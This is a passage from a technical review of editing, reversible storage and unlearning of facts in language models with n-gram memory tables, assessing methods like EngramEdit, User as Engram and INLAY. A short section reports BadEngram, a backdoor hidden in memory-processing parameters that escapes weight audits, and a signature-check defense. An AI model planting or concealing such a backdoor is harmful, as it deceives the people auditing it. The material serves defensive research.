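| Method | Right before, wrong after | Wrong before, right after |
|---|---|---|
| UnKE | 3.0% | 11.3% |
| MoEEdit | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| Direct slot finetuning | 5.1% | 0.4% |
| EngramEdit | 5.3% | 0.9% |

UnKE's high score thus comes mainly from new right answers. Perhaps training on questions and answers improved the model's answers to questions in general.

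But EngramEdit didn't do well in the first column either. It broke more correct answers than UnKE or MoEEdit, losing about one in eight of those the model originally had right. Cai and colleagues correctly conclude that the method retains most previously correct predictions, but the feed-forward editors retained more on this test, the reverse of the CounterFact result. It isn't clear why the two tests differ.

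### What the specificity tests leave out

Neither test covers other facts about the same subject. The unrelated prompts for the Darrieux edit are about people like Montesquieu, and those for ZsRE come from a general collection of questions. But an update to the "Danielle Darrieux" slot affects every sentence that names her, including ones about her films or birthplace. The only safeguard is the penalty on changes after "Danielle Darrieux is a", which covers one prompt. An edit could therefore score high on specificity even if it damaged the rest of the model's knowledge about her.

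STEM, an earlier design, shows how large this gap could be. Sadhukhan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *STEM*, replaced one matrix in some feed-forward blocks with a table that has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. For token t with internal state x, the block computes

y = W_d ( silu(W_g x) ⊙ U_t )

where U_t is the token's row, and W_d and W_g are ordinary matrices shared by all tokens. To edit the model, they take the vectors for "Spain" in every such layer and put those for "Germany" in their place. Given "The capital of Spain is", the model then favors Berlin over Madrid.

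When two names have different numbers of tokens, Sadhukhan and colleagues pad the shorter one, repeat its tokens, drop the less informative tokens of the longer one, or use the average of the new name's vectors for every token of the old name. After they replaced "United States of America" with "Czech Republic", the model answered a prompt about the capital with a paragraph on Prague. Replacing "United States" with "California" produced a paragraph on Sacramento.

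The swap makes the model treat one country as another, so Spain's language, currency and history would presumably change along with its capital. If a developer made the swap permanent, the edit could still score well on all three measures, because the model doesn't read the row for "Spain" when it answers questions about the capital of France. Sadhukhan and colleagues describe the edits as causing little collateral change but give no benchmark scores for them.

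Rows for single tokens also serve many meanings. *MoME* (2026) gives the example of "python", which has one row for both the programming language and the snake. An edit to the row for "United" would affect the United Kingdom and Manchester United as well as the United States. EngramEdit avoids much of this by using longer runs of tokens, and its δ is computed to change one relation rather than replace the whole subject. Asking the edited model other questions about each subject would be an easy way to test how well that works.

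### When the wording misses every updated slot

The generalization test has a similar limit. After 2,000 edits, half of all the failures came from the 78 CounterFact rewordings (2% of the total) that read none of the updates for their fact. About nine in ten of these prompts failed, roughly the rate expected without the edit.

The rewordings keep the subject's name and change the words around it, which is why so few prompts missed the updates. But a user might write "Ms Darrieux", describe her by a film she starred in, or ask in a language where her name is spelled differently. Such a prompt could miss every updated slot, and adding more English rewordings of the same kind wouldn't help. A developer could include aliases in the first step, but would have to think of them in advance.

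The same limit appears when a question depends on several facts. MQuAKE tests this with chains of two to four facts. In one case, the edits make the football manager Fernando Santos a citizen of the United Kingdom and make Emmerson Mnangagwa its head of state. The question is who the head of state is in Santos's country of citizenship. Because the question doesn't mention the United Kingdom, the model can't use it to read the slots that hold the second edit.

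EngramEdit got about 6% of the 3,000 cases right when the model had to answer immediately, about the same as ordinary finetuning of the feed-forward experts. Its accuracy rose to about 25% when the model wrote out its reasoning first, compared with 8.5% for finetuning. Writing "United Kingdom" as an intermediate step puts those tokens into the text, so the next lookup can find the edit.

| Facts in the chain | EngramEdit, with reasoning | Best other method, with reasoning |
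|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36.9% | 12.6% |
| 3 | 20.1% | 4.6% |
| 4 | 15.1% | 9.7% |

Three-quarters of the cases still failed, even though a case passed if the model correctly answered any one of several versions of the question. Some of those failures may be reasoning errors unrelated to the editing.

### Five thousand edits

Cai and colleagues continued the CounterFact run to 5,000 edits, which updated 22,778 slots. Only 49 edits failed on their own prompts, and 48 of those were among the 433 facts that shared an updated slot with another edited fact. The failure rate was 11% for facts that shared slots and 0.02% for the rest.

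This is promising for CounterFact, where few facts share slots, but less so for some practical uses. A developer who corrects twenty facts about one company would create many overlaps, because every prompt reads the slots for the company's name. None of these experiments tested many edits about a single subject.

Edits can also interfere with unrelated text. After 2,000 edits, the model failed 3.2% of the unrelated CounterFact prompts it had originally answered correctly. In 80% of these new errors, the model read slots that had been updated only for facts other than the one the prompt was paired with in the test. More edits mean more such slots, so measuring specificity after only a few edits would overestimate it.

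After 5,000 edits, the model kept over 96% of its average score on six general language and knowledge tasks, with 100 examples each. Its score fell most on judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Cai and colleagues suggest that the model may read different updated slots for the two sentences, which makes the rest of the model process them as less alike.

### Gated and learned-key memories

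LongCat-Flash-Lite averages the table's output with the ordinary token vector before the first layer, so an update always reaches the model at full strength. Engram and the n-gram memories in DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next have a gate that depends partly on the fetched rows, so changing a row changes both the stored value and how much of it gets through. The update is then no longer a simple linear problem. Cai and colleagues derive two ways to handle this but test neither. One optimizes the slots by gradient descent, and the other approximates the gate as linear near its current setting.

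A nearly closed gate can also weaken edits to the memory. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes two models whose n-gram memory was almost shut off during training. The gate ended at 0.0141 or less, and the memory changed the model's internal state by under 0.85%. With the gate at 0.0141, an update would have to be about 70 times as large to have the same effect as in an ungated table. An update could also open the gate, as Li's write to an Engram table did.

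There seems to be no equivalent test for learned-key memory. Lin and colleagues and Goyal and colleagues taught their models new facts and measured forgetting, but didn't test whether a new answer could replace an old one when the question was reworded.

*SCAN* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment on large models. It uses a transcoder, an added network that imitates a feed-forward block with a large set of features, few of which are active at once. Each feature has a key and a value, much like a memory slot. SCAN finds the features that contributed to the old answer and changes their values. In models of up to 8 billion parameters, general abilities held up after 3,000 edits. However, SCAN applies an edit only when the features behind a prompt overlap enough with a stored list. This check helps restrict edits to relevant prompts, which slot selection would have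 to do alone in a memory layer.

*Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* is closer in design, but uses small models trained on an invented world of entities and relations. Editing one value row in the memory changed the direct answer every time. The edited models also gave the correct new answer to two-step questions in 71% to 96% of cases, depending on the model and the random seed. Models without a memory, edited in a similar way, did so in at most 30% of cases.

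Those models didn't write out any reasoning. The model's internal state determines what is read from memory, so a model can look up an intermediate entity that never appears in the text, which an n-gram table can't do. If this carried over to full-sized language models, learned-key memory would have an advantage for corrections that should also change related facts. But the edits also changed facts they shouldn't have. Random unrelated facts changed in only about 0.1% of cases, while facts stored in the same unit as the edited one changed in 5% to 50%.

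EngramEdit's calculation should be easy to adapt to a learned-key layer, because the layer's weighted sum is linear in the slot values and the gate described earlier depends on the token's state, not on what the lookup returns. A developer could replace the ones in A with the slot weights, and set the penalties from the background read counts that sparse memory finetuning already collects. Rewordings would probably be less of an obstacle, since the paraphrases in Lin and colleagues' experiments shared many slots. Well-known facts like the name of the current president would still be difficult to change, because the model probably reads their slots when processing ordinary text too.

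## Storing new facts in separate slots that can be taken out again

EngramEdit left the old answers in place, so they came back when Cai and colleagues switched off its updates. This suggests that a good way to add new facts is to store each one separately and keep whatever is needed to remove it. A *reversible write* is a change to a memory table that the developer can undo exactly.

### Undoing a write

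If a developer teaches a model that the cat in *Rising Damp* is called Vienna by changing only 25 memory slots, copying the saved original values back into those slots restores the earlier model exactly. The developer doesn't need to test whether any trace of the name remains.

Removing a fact is more complicated when it shares a slot with another fact. Suppose a slot holds the value 2. Writing fact A raises it to 3, writing fact B then raises it to 7, and now we need to remove A.

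| How the developer removes A | Slot afterwards | Effect on B |
|---|---|---|
| Copy back the value saved before A | 2 | B is lost too |
| Subtract A's change of 1 | 6 | B's change of 4 stays |
| Undo B, undo A, then compute B again | depends on the new computation | B is as if A had never existed |

Subtracting A's change is quick, but it gives the right result only if B's change would have been the same without A. A gradient step for B depends on what the model already predicts, and EngramEdit solves for a whole batch of edits together, so in both cases B's change partly depends on A. Cai and colleagues also keep a single running total for each n-gram, so removing one of several facts that share an n-gram would require a separate record of each fact's contribution.

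Subtraction is exact, apart from rounding, in the simpler memory that Abdulla, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *TANSAR*, analyze. Their memory is a sum of one term per fact,

C = Σ_u β_u k_u v_uᵀ

where k_u is the key of fact u, v_u its value and β_u its strength. The program computes each term without looking at the others. Deleting fact m shifts what the memory returns for another fact j by −β_m (k_j · k_m) v_m. In simulations with 1,024 facts, the median shift was between 1% and 2%, and the most similar fact shifted by 8% to 18% on average. These shifts merely undo the disturbance that fact m caused when it arrived.

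Like memory slots, a LoRA kept in a separate file can be removed to restore the original model. Undoing edits is harder when they go directly into shared weights and nobody has saved the old values, which could otherwise be copied back. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) tried to reverse 1,000 MEMIT edits using only the edited weights. The best accuracy was between 47% and 67%, depending on the model. In *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) take on the harder task of reversing some edits while keeping others, again without the original model. Their method trains the repaired model toward an approximation of the original, so it can't guarantee an exact match.

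Saved values are no longer enough to undo an addition once the developer trains the whole model further with it in place. If the new training data includes the model's past answers and some mention Vienna, the backbone can learn the name too, and restoring the 25 slots then won't remove it. The backbone may also adjust to the new slot values, so that taking them out damages something else. It isn't clear how quickly either happens in practice. The developer could take out every addition before training the backbone and put them back afterwards, but the slot values were computed for the old backbone and might not work as well with the new one.

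### User as Engram

Li built a system around reversible writes in June 2026. *User as Engram* is meant for a personal assistant that serves many people from one model while keeping separate facts about each of them. It works like this:

1. Each fact has a trigger phrase, such as "My doctor's name is Dr." The last two tokens and the last three tokens each go through eight hash functions, which together select about 16 slots.
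2. A program computes values for those slots that make the model continue with the right name.
3. The program saves the slot numbers and new values in a small file for that user, about 88 kilobytes for 100 facts. A LoRA for the same user takes 14.2 megabytes.
4. When the user sends a request, the server saves the original values of the affected slots, writes in the user's values, runs the model and puts the originals back.

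The fastest way to compute a value is to solve for it directly. If u is the vector with which the model's output layer scores the answer's first token, the program sets the row to e = W_V⁺u, where W_V⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of the matrix that processes fetched rows. The memory output W_V e then points toward the answer. This takes less than a millisecond, but with 100 facts per user, the model ranked the right token first for only 6% of them. Fifteen gradient steps on each fact's slots raised this to 38%, and optimizing all of a user's slots together raised it to 68%, while a LoRA recalled all 100 facts.

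A developer can remove all of a user's facts exactly by restoring the original values. But because the facts are optimized jointly, the values for one fact may depend on the others. The clean way to remove a single fact is therefore to drop it from the list and optimize the rest again.

Li's finding that a LoRA for one user more than tripled the prediction error on unrelated text comes from a test of both LoRAs and slots with 20 invented users. The test measured error in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions. The unedited model scored about 0.73. The LoRA raised this by 1.784 on average, while the slots raised it by 0.00005, presumably because the model occasionally reads a changed slot when processing unrelated text.

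The gap is large enough that the details don't change the conclusion, but it overstates the practical benefit because a server can load a LoRA only for its own user, as it does with slots. Any damage is then limited to that user's other questions. The damage also depends on the model. Li trained a LoRA for each user on four ordinary instruction-tuned models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and on average the models improved at questions that required reasoning about the user's facts. At most 20% of users got worse results, compared with 85% on Li's own model, which had no instruction tuning.

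For all 16 facts that Li checked, with two ways of computing the values, the model's internal state changed only at the trigger's position, and the change was exactly zero everywhere else. This probably holds only if the trigger comes at the end of the prompt, because attention could carry the change to later positions even if those positions read no changed slot.

### What the trigger phrase can and can't do

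User as Engram has the same difficulty with rewording as EngramEdit, and the results for individual prompts show it clearly. Li wrote each fact under one phrase and checked how highly the model ranked the right answer after other phrases:

| Fact written under | Prompt | Rank of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| "My doctor's name is Dr." | "My physician's name is Dr." | 1 |
| "My doctor's name is Dr." | "Who is my doctor? Dr." | 55 |
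| "My favorite spice is" | "My preferred spice is" | 33 |
| "My favorite spice is" | "I love the spice" | 1,400 |

Half of the 20 prompts worked, including the original phrases. The physician prompt worked because it ends in the same words as the trigger. But "My dentist's name is Dr." ends in those words too, so the model would presumably give the doctor's name there. All of Li's rewordings are about the stored fact, so they can't reveal this kind of error.

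Writing each fact under all five of its phrases made all 20 prompts work. Li tested the same phrases used to store the facts, so this is weak evidence that a phrase nobody anticipated would work.

Shared triggers also cause problems between users, because many people will tell an assistant "My doctor's name is Dr." followed by different names. Li claims in the abstract that many users' facts can sit in one table at once without loss, but this holds only if their triggers differ. When Li combined one user's facts with two sets of company facts, recall of the user's facts stayed near 65%. Adding a second user with the same kinds of phrases reduced it to 8%. In another test, with every user's values in the table together, 46% of the probes for leaks between users succeeded. Loading and restoring one user's values at a time reduced this to 6%, and Li attributes the remaining leaks to users who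 happened to have the same answer.

Recall also falls as one user's facts accumulate. With joint optimization, recall fell from 68% at 100 facts to 35% at 1,000, while a LoRA's recall fell to 38%. When Li wrote each fact separately, recall stayed at 98% or above in the best models. Li attributes the drop to interference among slots that are active together and rules out a shortage of space, since the facts occupied less than 1% of the table. Much of the interference probably comes from facts whose prompts share short phrases and so read the same slots, and a larger table wouldn't separate those facts.

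The slots can't combine facts either. Li stored 63 pairs such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked questions that needed both facts, such as where the user's doctor works. The model recalled 99% of the individual facts. It correctly answered 91% of the combined questions when their wording matched the second fact's trigger, but 13% when it didn't.

To get around this, Li trained one LoRA on questions about ten other invented users, with the relevant facts in the prompt, and shared it among all users. The shared adapter and a user's slots together answered 44% of indirect questions, compared with 23% for the slots alone and 6% for a separate LoRA per user. However, the shared adapter is always on, and it raised the loss on unrelated text by 0.386 bits per byte, a substantial side effect to which the slots add almost nothing. Restoring slots also can't remove the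 data of the ten users whose facts trained the adapter. In a real service, those users might be customers.

Li also reports that this combination beats retrieval with a larger model once there are about 100 facts to search. The comparison is unfair to retrieval because Li enlarged the search pool with facts about other users, while the slots still held only the 34 facts about the person asking. A real assistant would search that person's own records, and if those grew to 1,000 facts, the slots would have to hold all of them too.

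It isn't clear how well the method would work in large models. Li trained four small models for these experiments, with 178 million to 1.2 billion parameters, because no trained Engram model was public at the time. The largest recalled every test fact when Li wrote to the memory in layer 11, but only a quarter of them when Li wrote to layer 2 with the same amount of optimization. This matters because Qwen placed the only n-gram memory of its new architecture at layer 2, partly so that the server can fetch rows while the first layer runs. More optimization might improve recall at layer 2, since EngramEdit succeeded with a memory that enters before the first layer. Li is the paper's only author and works at a company, Pine AI, so an independent replication on a larger model would be valuable.

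### Other removable stores

Several other systems leave the original model unchanged and put new knowledge in a separate store. They include two earlier editing methods, GRACE (2023) and WISE (2024), and two systems from August 2026, Engram Adapter and INLAY. These systems differ in how small a piece of knowledge a developer can remove.

| System | What it stores | When it applies | What removal means |
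|---|---|---|---|
| User as Engram | Slot values for each user | The text contains the end of a trigger phrase | Restoring the old values removes that user's facts |
| Engram Adapter | An n-gram table for a subject area, with its own gates and matrices | Training used the rows for a phrase, and the gate lets them through | Detaching the adapter removes the whole subject area |
| GRACE | A list of keys, each with a trained vector | The model's internal state is close enough to a key | Deleting an entry removes that edit |
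| WISE | An extra feed-forward network trained on the edits | A router examines the model's activations | Switching off the network removes all its edits |
| INLAY | A question's embedding and the tokens of its answer | A new question is similar enough and passes further checks | Deleting a row removes that edit |

Engram Adapter is the n-gram memory that Hou and Wang added to Qwen models for news or medical questions. It has 12 tables of 90,007 rows and records which rows training used. At each position, it looks up four rows for each n-gram and ignores them unless training used all four. A gate then scales the result. If a fraction ρ of the rows is in use and the four lookups are independent, an n-gram absent from the training data should pass the four-row check with probability ρ⁴, or about 0.8% for ρ = 0.3.

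In practice, 26% to 28% of tokens in text from the other subject activated the adapter, some of them in phrases that both subjects share. Hou and Wang attribute the excess false matches to the uneven distribution of n-grams in natural language, but their hash formula suggests a simpler reason. The four functions compute the same sum and differ only by an added constant, so two n-grams that share a row under one function share a row under all four. This makes the probability of a false match closer to ρ than to ρ⁴.

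The gate and the output matrix kept the effect small anyway, with the adapter's output averaging about 0.08% of the size of the model's internal state. Attaching the news adapter changed 7.6% of the answers to medical questions, but about as many changed from wrong to right as from right to wrong. The advantage over LoRA was greatest on a set of legal tasks, where the original 8-billion-parameter model scored 71.9%, compared with 72.5% with the news adapter and 44.7% with a news LoRA. A gentler LoRA that learned the news task about equally well still lowered the score to 61.1%.

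Detaching the adapter restores the original model exactly. Removing a single medical fact is harder, because all the training examples shaped the same gates and output matrices. Hou and Wang didn't test removing single facts, and they leave switching between several adapters to future work.

GRACE allows finer removal. *Reversible Lifelong Model Editing via Semantic Routing-Based LoRA* (Luo, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes GRACE as replacing a layer's output with a stored vector when the input falls within a set distance of a key. Abdulla and colleagues classify deletion as exact for GRACE because removing an entry restores the unedited layer for that key. They classify it as inexact for WISE because WISE trains and merges parts of its side network, which leaves no separate piece belonging to a single edit.

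Luo and colleagues give each edit its own small LoRA, which the model uses only when the input closely matches a stored key. Deleting the key restores the original answer. They describe this as the first reversible editing method, but GRACE entries could already be removed in the same way. Their design shows that a LoRA can have an address and needn't affect every input, so Li's comparison is really between changes with and without an address.

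INLAY takes the idea furthest by storing answers as text tokens. Singh (2026), in *On Scope Classification and Current Knowledge-Editing Benchmarks*, keeps the model frozen and uses a separate sentence encoder to compare each question with the stored ones. If one matches, INLAY raises the score of each token of its answer in turn until the model has written the whole answer. Storing a question and its answer takes 5 to 15 milliseconds. These pairs should also transfer to a new model better than trained slot values, because neither the encoded questions nor the answers depend on the model's internal states. However, the model can only recite a stored answer, not reason with it.

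INLAY did well on CounterFact, but its method for choosing when to apply an edit worked poorly. On Qwen2.5-7B, its specificity was 82%, compared with 100% for WISE. Singh also used RippleEdits, a test that includes other facts about the edited subject. The tests of EngramEdit left these facts out. On preserving them, the unedited Qwen model scored 37%, INLAY scored 17%, and putting the edit in the prompt scored 41%. Putting the edit in the prompt also had the best overall result on RippleEdits.

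In the same tests, GRACE had an edit success rate of zero on CounterFact with three different models. Singh suggests that GRACE rarely recognizes reworded prompts, but that wouldn't explain why it failed on the edit prompts themselves. Luo and colleagues measured an F1 of 0.69 for GRACE on ZsRE with a different model, so Singh's setup may have caused the zero scores.

Singh's main finding is that standard editing tests can't measure whether a system correctly ignores the stored edits when none applies. Every question in these tests concerns an edited fact, so a system that always applies the nearest edit does as well as possible. Singh tried every option on 1,689 questions, and ignoring the edits was never the only option that worked. After Singh deleted the matching row for about half of the questions, ignoring the edits was the only option that worked for 52. This matters for removal because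 a similarity search always returns a row, even if the matching one is gone. When a developer deletes the row about a user's doctor, the nearest remaining row may be about the user's dentist, and the system has to reject it.

### Write logs and tampering

If someone asks a company to delete their data, the company first has to find everything that came from it. A log can make this possible by recording each write's source, the slots it changed, the old and new values, and the model version. The developer can then look up the source and undo the writes that came from it. Abdulla and colleagues keep a similar record of the rules that each edit adds. Deleting an edit in their system also removes the rule that had marked the previous fact as out of date, so that fact becomes available again.

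Singh argues that removable rows could help companies comply with legal rights to deletion, but notes that INLAY doesn't claim to meet any particular legal standard. Deleting a row may still leave the same personal data in the log and its backups. A fact may also have several writes, one for each phrase, and deleting only some of them would leave it available under the other phrases. In a system like Li's, a server crash between loading and restoring could leave one person's facts in the table for the next person.

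Making a store easy to write to also makes tampering easier. Singh points out that someone with access could quickly insert false answers and would leave no obvious trace unless the system logs every write. Access to the store therefore needs as much protection as access to the model's weights.

Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed in *BadEngram* that changes confined to a model's memory components can plant harmful behavior that stays hidden until a particular phrase appears. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, they changed only the parameters that process the memory table's output, not the table itself or the backbone, so an audit that compares only those two would miss the change.

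As a defense, Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that checks all the memory components against a list signed by the model's publisher before loading them. It accepted the original Qwen model and rejected the altered one. It can't detect a model that was already malicious when the publisher signed it. The check also isn't enough for a service that writes new facts every day, because legitimate writes change the table too. Keeping each user's values in a separate file, as Li does, would let the service check the original table against the publisher's list and sign each user's file itself.

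## Deleting a fact learned in pretraining

A developer who taught a model the name of the cat in *Rising Damp* can remove it by restoring the saved slot values. This doesn't work for a fact from pretraining, such as Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue. The memory table changed gradually over billions of tokens of text on every subject, so no earlier version lacks only that fact. The developer instead has to work out which slots to clear and how to tell whether the fact is gone.

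### What deleting a fact can mean

Researchers use "unlearning" for at least two goals. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates them by the model a perfect method would produce. Let D be the training data, S the examples to be removed (the "forget set"), and A(D) the model trained on D.

- *Untraining* aims for A(D without S), the model that training would have produced if those examples had never been in the data.
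- *Unlearning*, a word they would reserve for the more ambitious goal, aims for A(D without S_full). S_full contains every training example of the same knowledge or behavior, including the ones nobody listed.

Most papers still use "unlearning" for both.

Suppose 200 web pages mention that Darrieux's mother tongue was French, and the owner of one page asks for its removal. A model trained on the other 199 pages would still have learned the fact, so a perfectly untrained model should go on answering "French". A standard measure of how much one example matters is its memorization score:

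mem(i) = Pr[right answer on example i, trained with i] − Pr[right answer on example i, trained without i]

If the two probabilities are 0.95 and 0.94, the score is 0.01 and there is almost nothing for untraining to remove. For a private address that appears on a single page, the probabilities might be 0.90 and 0.01, and untraining should remove the address.

Untraining also has a stricter definition. Training involves chance, so retraining twice gives two slightly different models. If U is the model after untraining, then for every set R of possible parameter values, the method has to satisfy

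Pr[A(D without S) is in R] ≤ e^ε · Pr[U is in R] + δ

and the same inequality with the two models swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, no property of the parameters is more than about 11% likelier in one model than in the other. Checking this for a large language model would take many full retrainings, so in practice researchers compare behavior.

A model's outputs can be misleading about whether a fact has been deleted, because a model may not output everything it stores. *Suppression* stops a model from outputting a fact that it still stores, while *erasure* removes the fact from the parameters. Suppressing the answer "French" doesn't untrain the model, since a model never trained on the pages would have nothing from them to suppress. Untraining doesn't guarantee erasure either, because the model may have learned the fact from other pages.

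### Which test bears on which meaning

| Test | A bad result means | A good result means |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The fact isn't even suppressed | The model suppresses it for this wording, at least |
| Rewordings | Suppression depends on the wording | Suppression is broader, but the fact may still be stored |
| Internal probe | The model's internal states still carry the answer | This probe can't read the answer |
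| Relearning test | The fact returns faster than in a model that never had it, so traces remained | Erasure is more likely, at least against this kind of retraining |
| Comparison with a model never trained on the data | The data still has an effect | Untraining worked, as far as the comparison can tell |

*Erasing Without Remembering* (2025) found that the existing unlearning methods it tested did not reliably make models forget rephrased versions of the text they were meant to remove.

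An unlearning method can suppress a fact without erasing it. This is easiest to see at the network's last step, where an output layer turns the internal state into a score for each token. Suppose the state consists of two numbers, and the second is 3 whenever the question is about Darrieux's language. The output layer scores "French" as the first number plus twice the second, and "English" as the first number alone, so "French" leads by 6. If an unlearning method changes the output layer so that "English" also gets twice the second number, the two scores become equal. But the second number is still 3, so anyone who inspects the state can still recover the answer.

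*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. Adding the same amount to every token's score doesn't change the output probabilities. If moving the internal state in some direction adds nearly the same amount to every score, information stored along that direction hardly shows in the output. The rest of the network determines how much information the state contains, and the output layer determines how much of it shows, so the state can contain a lot while the output reveals almost none. The proof shows that a method can suppress a fact without erasing it, but experiments are needed to show whether existing methods do this.

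To find out, they trained a new output layer, called a probe, for each layer of several unlearned models. They trained each probe on 80% of the questions about the forgotten material and tested it on the other 20%. One question, from a test based on BBC news, asked in what year Elton John and David Furnish had their stag party. Models unlearned with three different methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000, while probes at a late layer of the same models gave the correct answer, 2005. Across three benchmarks, probes usually recovered more of the forgotten material than the models' own output did.

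The size of the leak is less certain, because a probe can also learn facts from its own training data. One of the benchmarks has 400 questions about 20 invented authors, so a random split will put questions about the same author in both the probe's training and test sets. Training and testing the same probe on a model that never saw these authors would show how much the probe learns this way.

Reisizadeh and colleagues also retrained the unlearned news models for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten text. One common method, negative preference optimization (NPO), trains a model to make the unwanted text less probable than it was originally. NPO had cut the score for word-for-word reproduction of the articles from 56.3 to 0.3, but the brief retraining raised it to 41.5. With their own method, which trains the model against the probes, the score rose only from 0.9 to 26.8. They describe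 this as 61% lower than the score for a rival method designed to resist retraining, but their results list that score as 41.3, which makes theirs 35% lower. Some of the recovery may be ordinary learning from the retraining text, so a relearning test needs a comparison with a model that was not previously trained on the material.

### Why slots might make deletion easy

The hope that memory slots will make deletion easy rests on three premises:

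1. A developer can find the slots that hold the fact.
2. Those slots hold little else.
3. No other part of the model holds the fact or can infer it.

If all three are true, clearing the slots deletes the fact and leaves the rest of the model intact. If the second is false, clearing them damages other knowledge, and if either of the others is false, the fact remains.

### Finding the slots

To find the slots for Darrieux's mother tongue, a developer could list the ones that the model reads for every rewording of the question, as Lin and colleagues did for newly taught facts. But Lin and colleagues also knew which slots training had changed. The developer would have no such record for a pretrained fact, and the list will include slots that only help the model predict that the name of a language comes next.

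The developer could then rank the listed slots by how much switching each one off lowers the probability of "French", but this may pick out the wrong slots. Guo and colleagues made more robust edits, with fewer side effects, by changing the parts of a network that look up a fact rather than parts chosen for their effect on the output. In a memory layer, the equivalent mistake would be to clear the slots that help turn a retrieved fact into the word "French" and miss the ones that connect Darrieux with the language. The deletion would then look successful when tested with a direct question, even though the slots holding that connection remained.

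So a developer could plausibly find the slots, but a drop in the answer's probability isn't enough to show that they are the right ones.

### What else the slots hold

A slot that the model reads for Darrieux may store more general knowledge, such as the fact that French film stars speak French. Clearing it would then also weaken the model's answers about Jeanne Moreau.

Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested how cleanly memorized text can be removed from an ordinary network. They trained a small model on 20,000 children's stories plus 100 repeated 128 times so that the model memorized them. In a second version, they attached strings of random tokens to the repeated stories. They then used two standard methods to find the neurons responsible for the memorized text and switched those neurons off. One method removed the random strings very effectively. Both were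 less effective on the natural stories, and removing those damaged the model's predictions on other stories more.

Their explanation is that a network memorizes natural text by reusing the features it needs for natural text in general. They prove that training a simplified linear network doesn't reach the solution that keeps memorized text separate from those general features. A fact like Darrieux's mother tongue is much more like a story than a random string. A memory layer should separate facts better than an ordinary network because each token reads so few slots, but its training doesn't reward keeping one fact per slot.

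A developer could at least measure the overlap. In *Learning with Unlearning*, Vahedifar, Bozorgtabar and Zhang (2026) score every weight in a network twice, once on the data to keep and once on the data to delete. The score is the average squared gradient, which is high if a small change to the weight would change the loss a lot. They divide each score by a cutoff, so that a value above 1 counts as important. Suppose the retained and deleted data must differ by a factor of 2 in how important a weight is to them. The method resets a weight that scores 3 on the data to delete and 1.2 on the data to keep. If the scores are 3 and 2, the weight matters to both sets, so the method adjusts it in a direction that raises the loss on the data to delete without, to a first approximation, raising the loss on the data to keep.

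Most of their tests use image classifiers, but the same scores would be easy to compute for memory slots. However, the scores wouldn't establish that a clean set of slots exists. The cutoffs are quantiles, so a fixed share of the weights always counts as important to the deleted data, however widely that knowledge is spread across the network.

### Other copies of the fact

A developer could clear exactly the right slots and still not delete a fact, because the backbone might also hold it. Cheng and colleagues' Engram model still answered some factual questions correctly with its memory switched off. Some of those answers may be lucky guesses, but clearing a few slots can hardly remove a fact that the model still produces with every slot switched off.

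Work on ordinary networks also suggests that narrow changes tend to leave some of the original knowledge in place. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tested six editing and unlearning methods on five models and could often recover the original answers after localized changes. Making the changes harder to get around also made them affect neighboring facts more.

Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) argue in *FIT to Forget* that a very sparse update leaves knowledge in the parameters it doesn't touch, where later training can revive it. Their method handles long series of deletion requests. For each request, it masks the model's layers one at a time, measures how much the loss changes, and updates the quarter of the layers with the largest effect. After 300 requests, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model kept nearly all of its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The method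 resisted some attempts to recover the deleted material better than the alternatives did, and others about as well as the best alternative.

This fits the argument against narrow deletion but doesn't prove it. The alternatives differ from FIT in many ways besides how many parameters they change, and Xu and colleagues chose a quarter of the layers as the best compromise between forgetting and general ability. PISCES, the narrow editor in their comparison, failed because it damaged the model too much rather than changing it too little. The model's MMLU score fell to about 26%, roughly what guessing would give. Still, a quarter of the layers in that Llama model contains well over a billion parameters. If deletion needs updates of that size, clearing a few dozen slots won't be enough.

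### Facts that follow from other facts

A model can also work out a deleted fact from others it still has, even if the slots for the deleted fact are empty. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), a different paper from the one by Reisizadeh and colleagues with the same main title, gives the example of deleting the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still stores the facts that Mount Fuji has a crater at the summit and that volcanic activity forms craters, it can easily infer the deleted fact.

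They measured how common this is by unlearning 200 facts in each of two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The procedure has four steps:

1. Take a fact that the model knows from pretraining, such as that the firm B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto.
2. Ask the model about related statements, each to be answered with yes, no or unknown, and keep those it affirms with reasonable confidence.
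3. Build chains of up to three such statements that lead from the firm to the building.
4. Give the chains to another language model, which rates from 0 to 5 how strongly they imply the original fact.

The effectiveness score is the average share by which unlearning lowers this rating. A score of 1 means nothing is left to infer, and 0 means unlearning made no difference. For comparison, Wei and colleagues also calculated the score from the target fact alone. These are three of the 40 results, with two of the unlearning methods, NPO and SCRUB:

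| Model and method | Target fact alone | With related facts | Other nearby answers unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SCRUB through LoRA | 0.21 | 0.03 | 99.7% |
| Llama, NPO through LoRA | 0.69 | 0.59 | 93.6% |
| Qwen, SCRUB on all parameters | 0.96 | 0.94 | 60.7% |

Counting related facts lowered the score by at least 20% in most cases. Methods that spared the surrounding knowledge usually left the target easy to infer, and those that made it hard to infer often damaged everything nearby. The NPO result in the table is an exception because it removed 94% of the supporting facts and left most other nearby answers unchanged, but no method did this consistently.

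Some of the inferences are only good guesses. In the Brookfield case, the remaining facts were that the firm is known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owns Brookfield Place, which doesn't prove that the firm designed the building. The ratings also measure what a capable reader could conclude from the model's remaining knowledge, not what the model would say. With EngramEdit, models rarely combined two edited facts unless they wrote out their reasoning, but many current models do write it out, so this gives little protection against their inferring a deleted fact.

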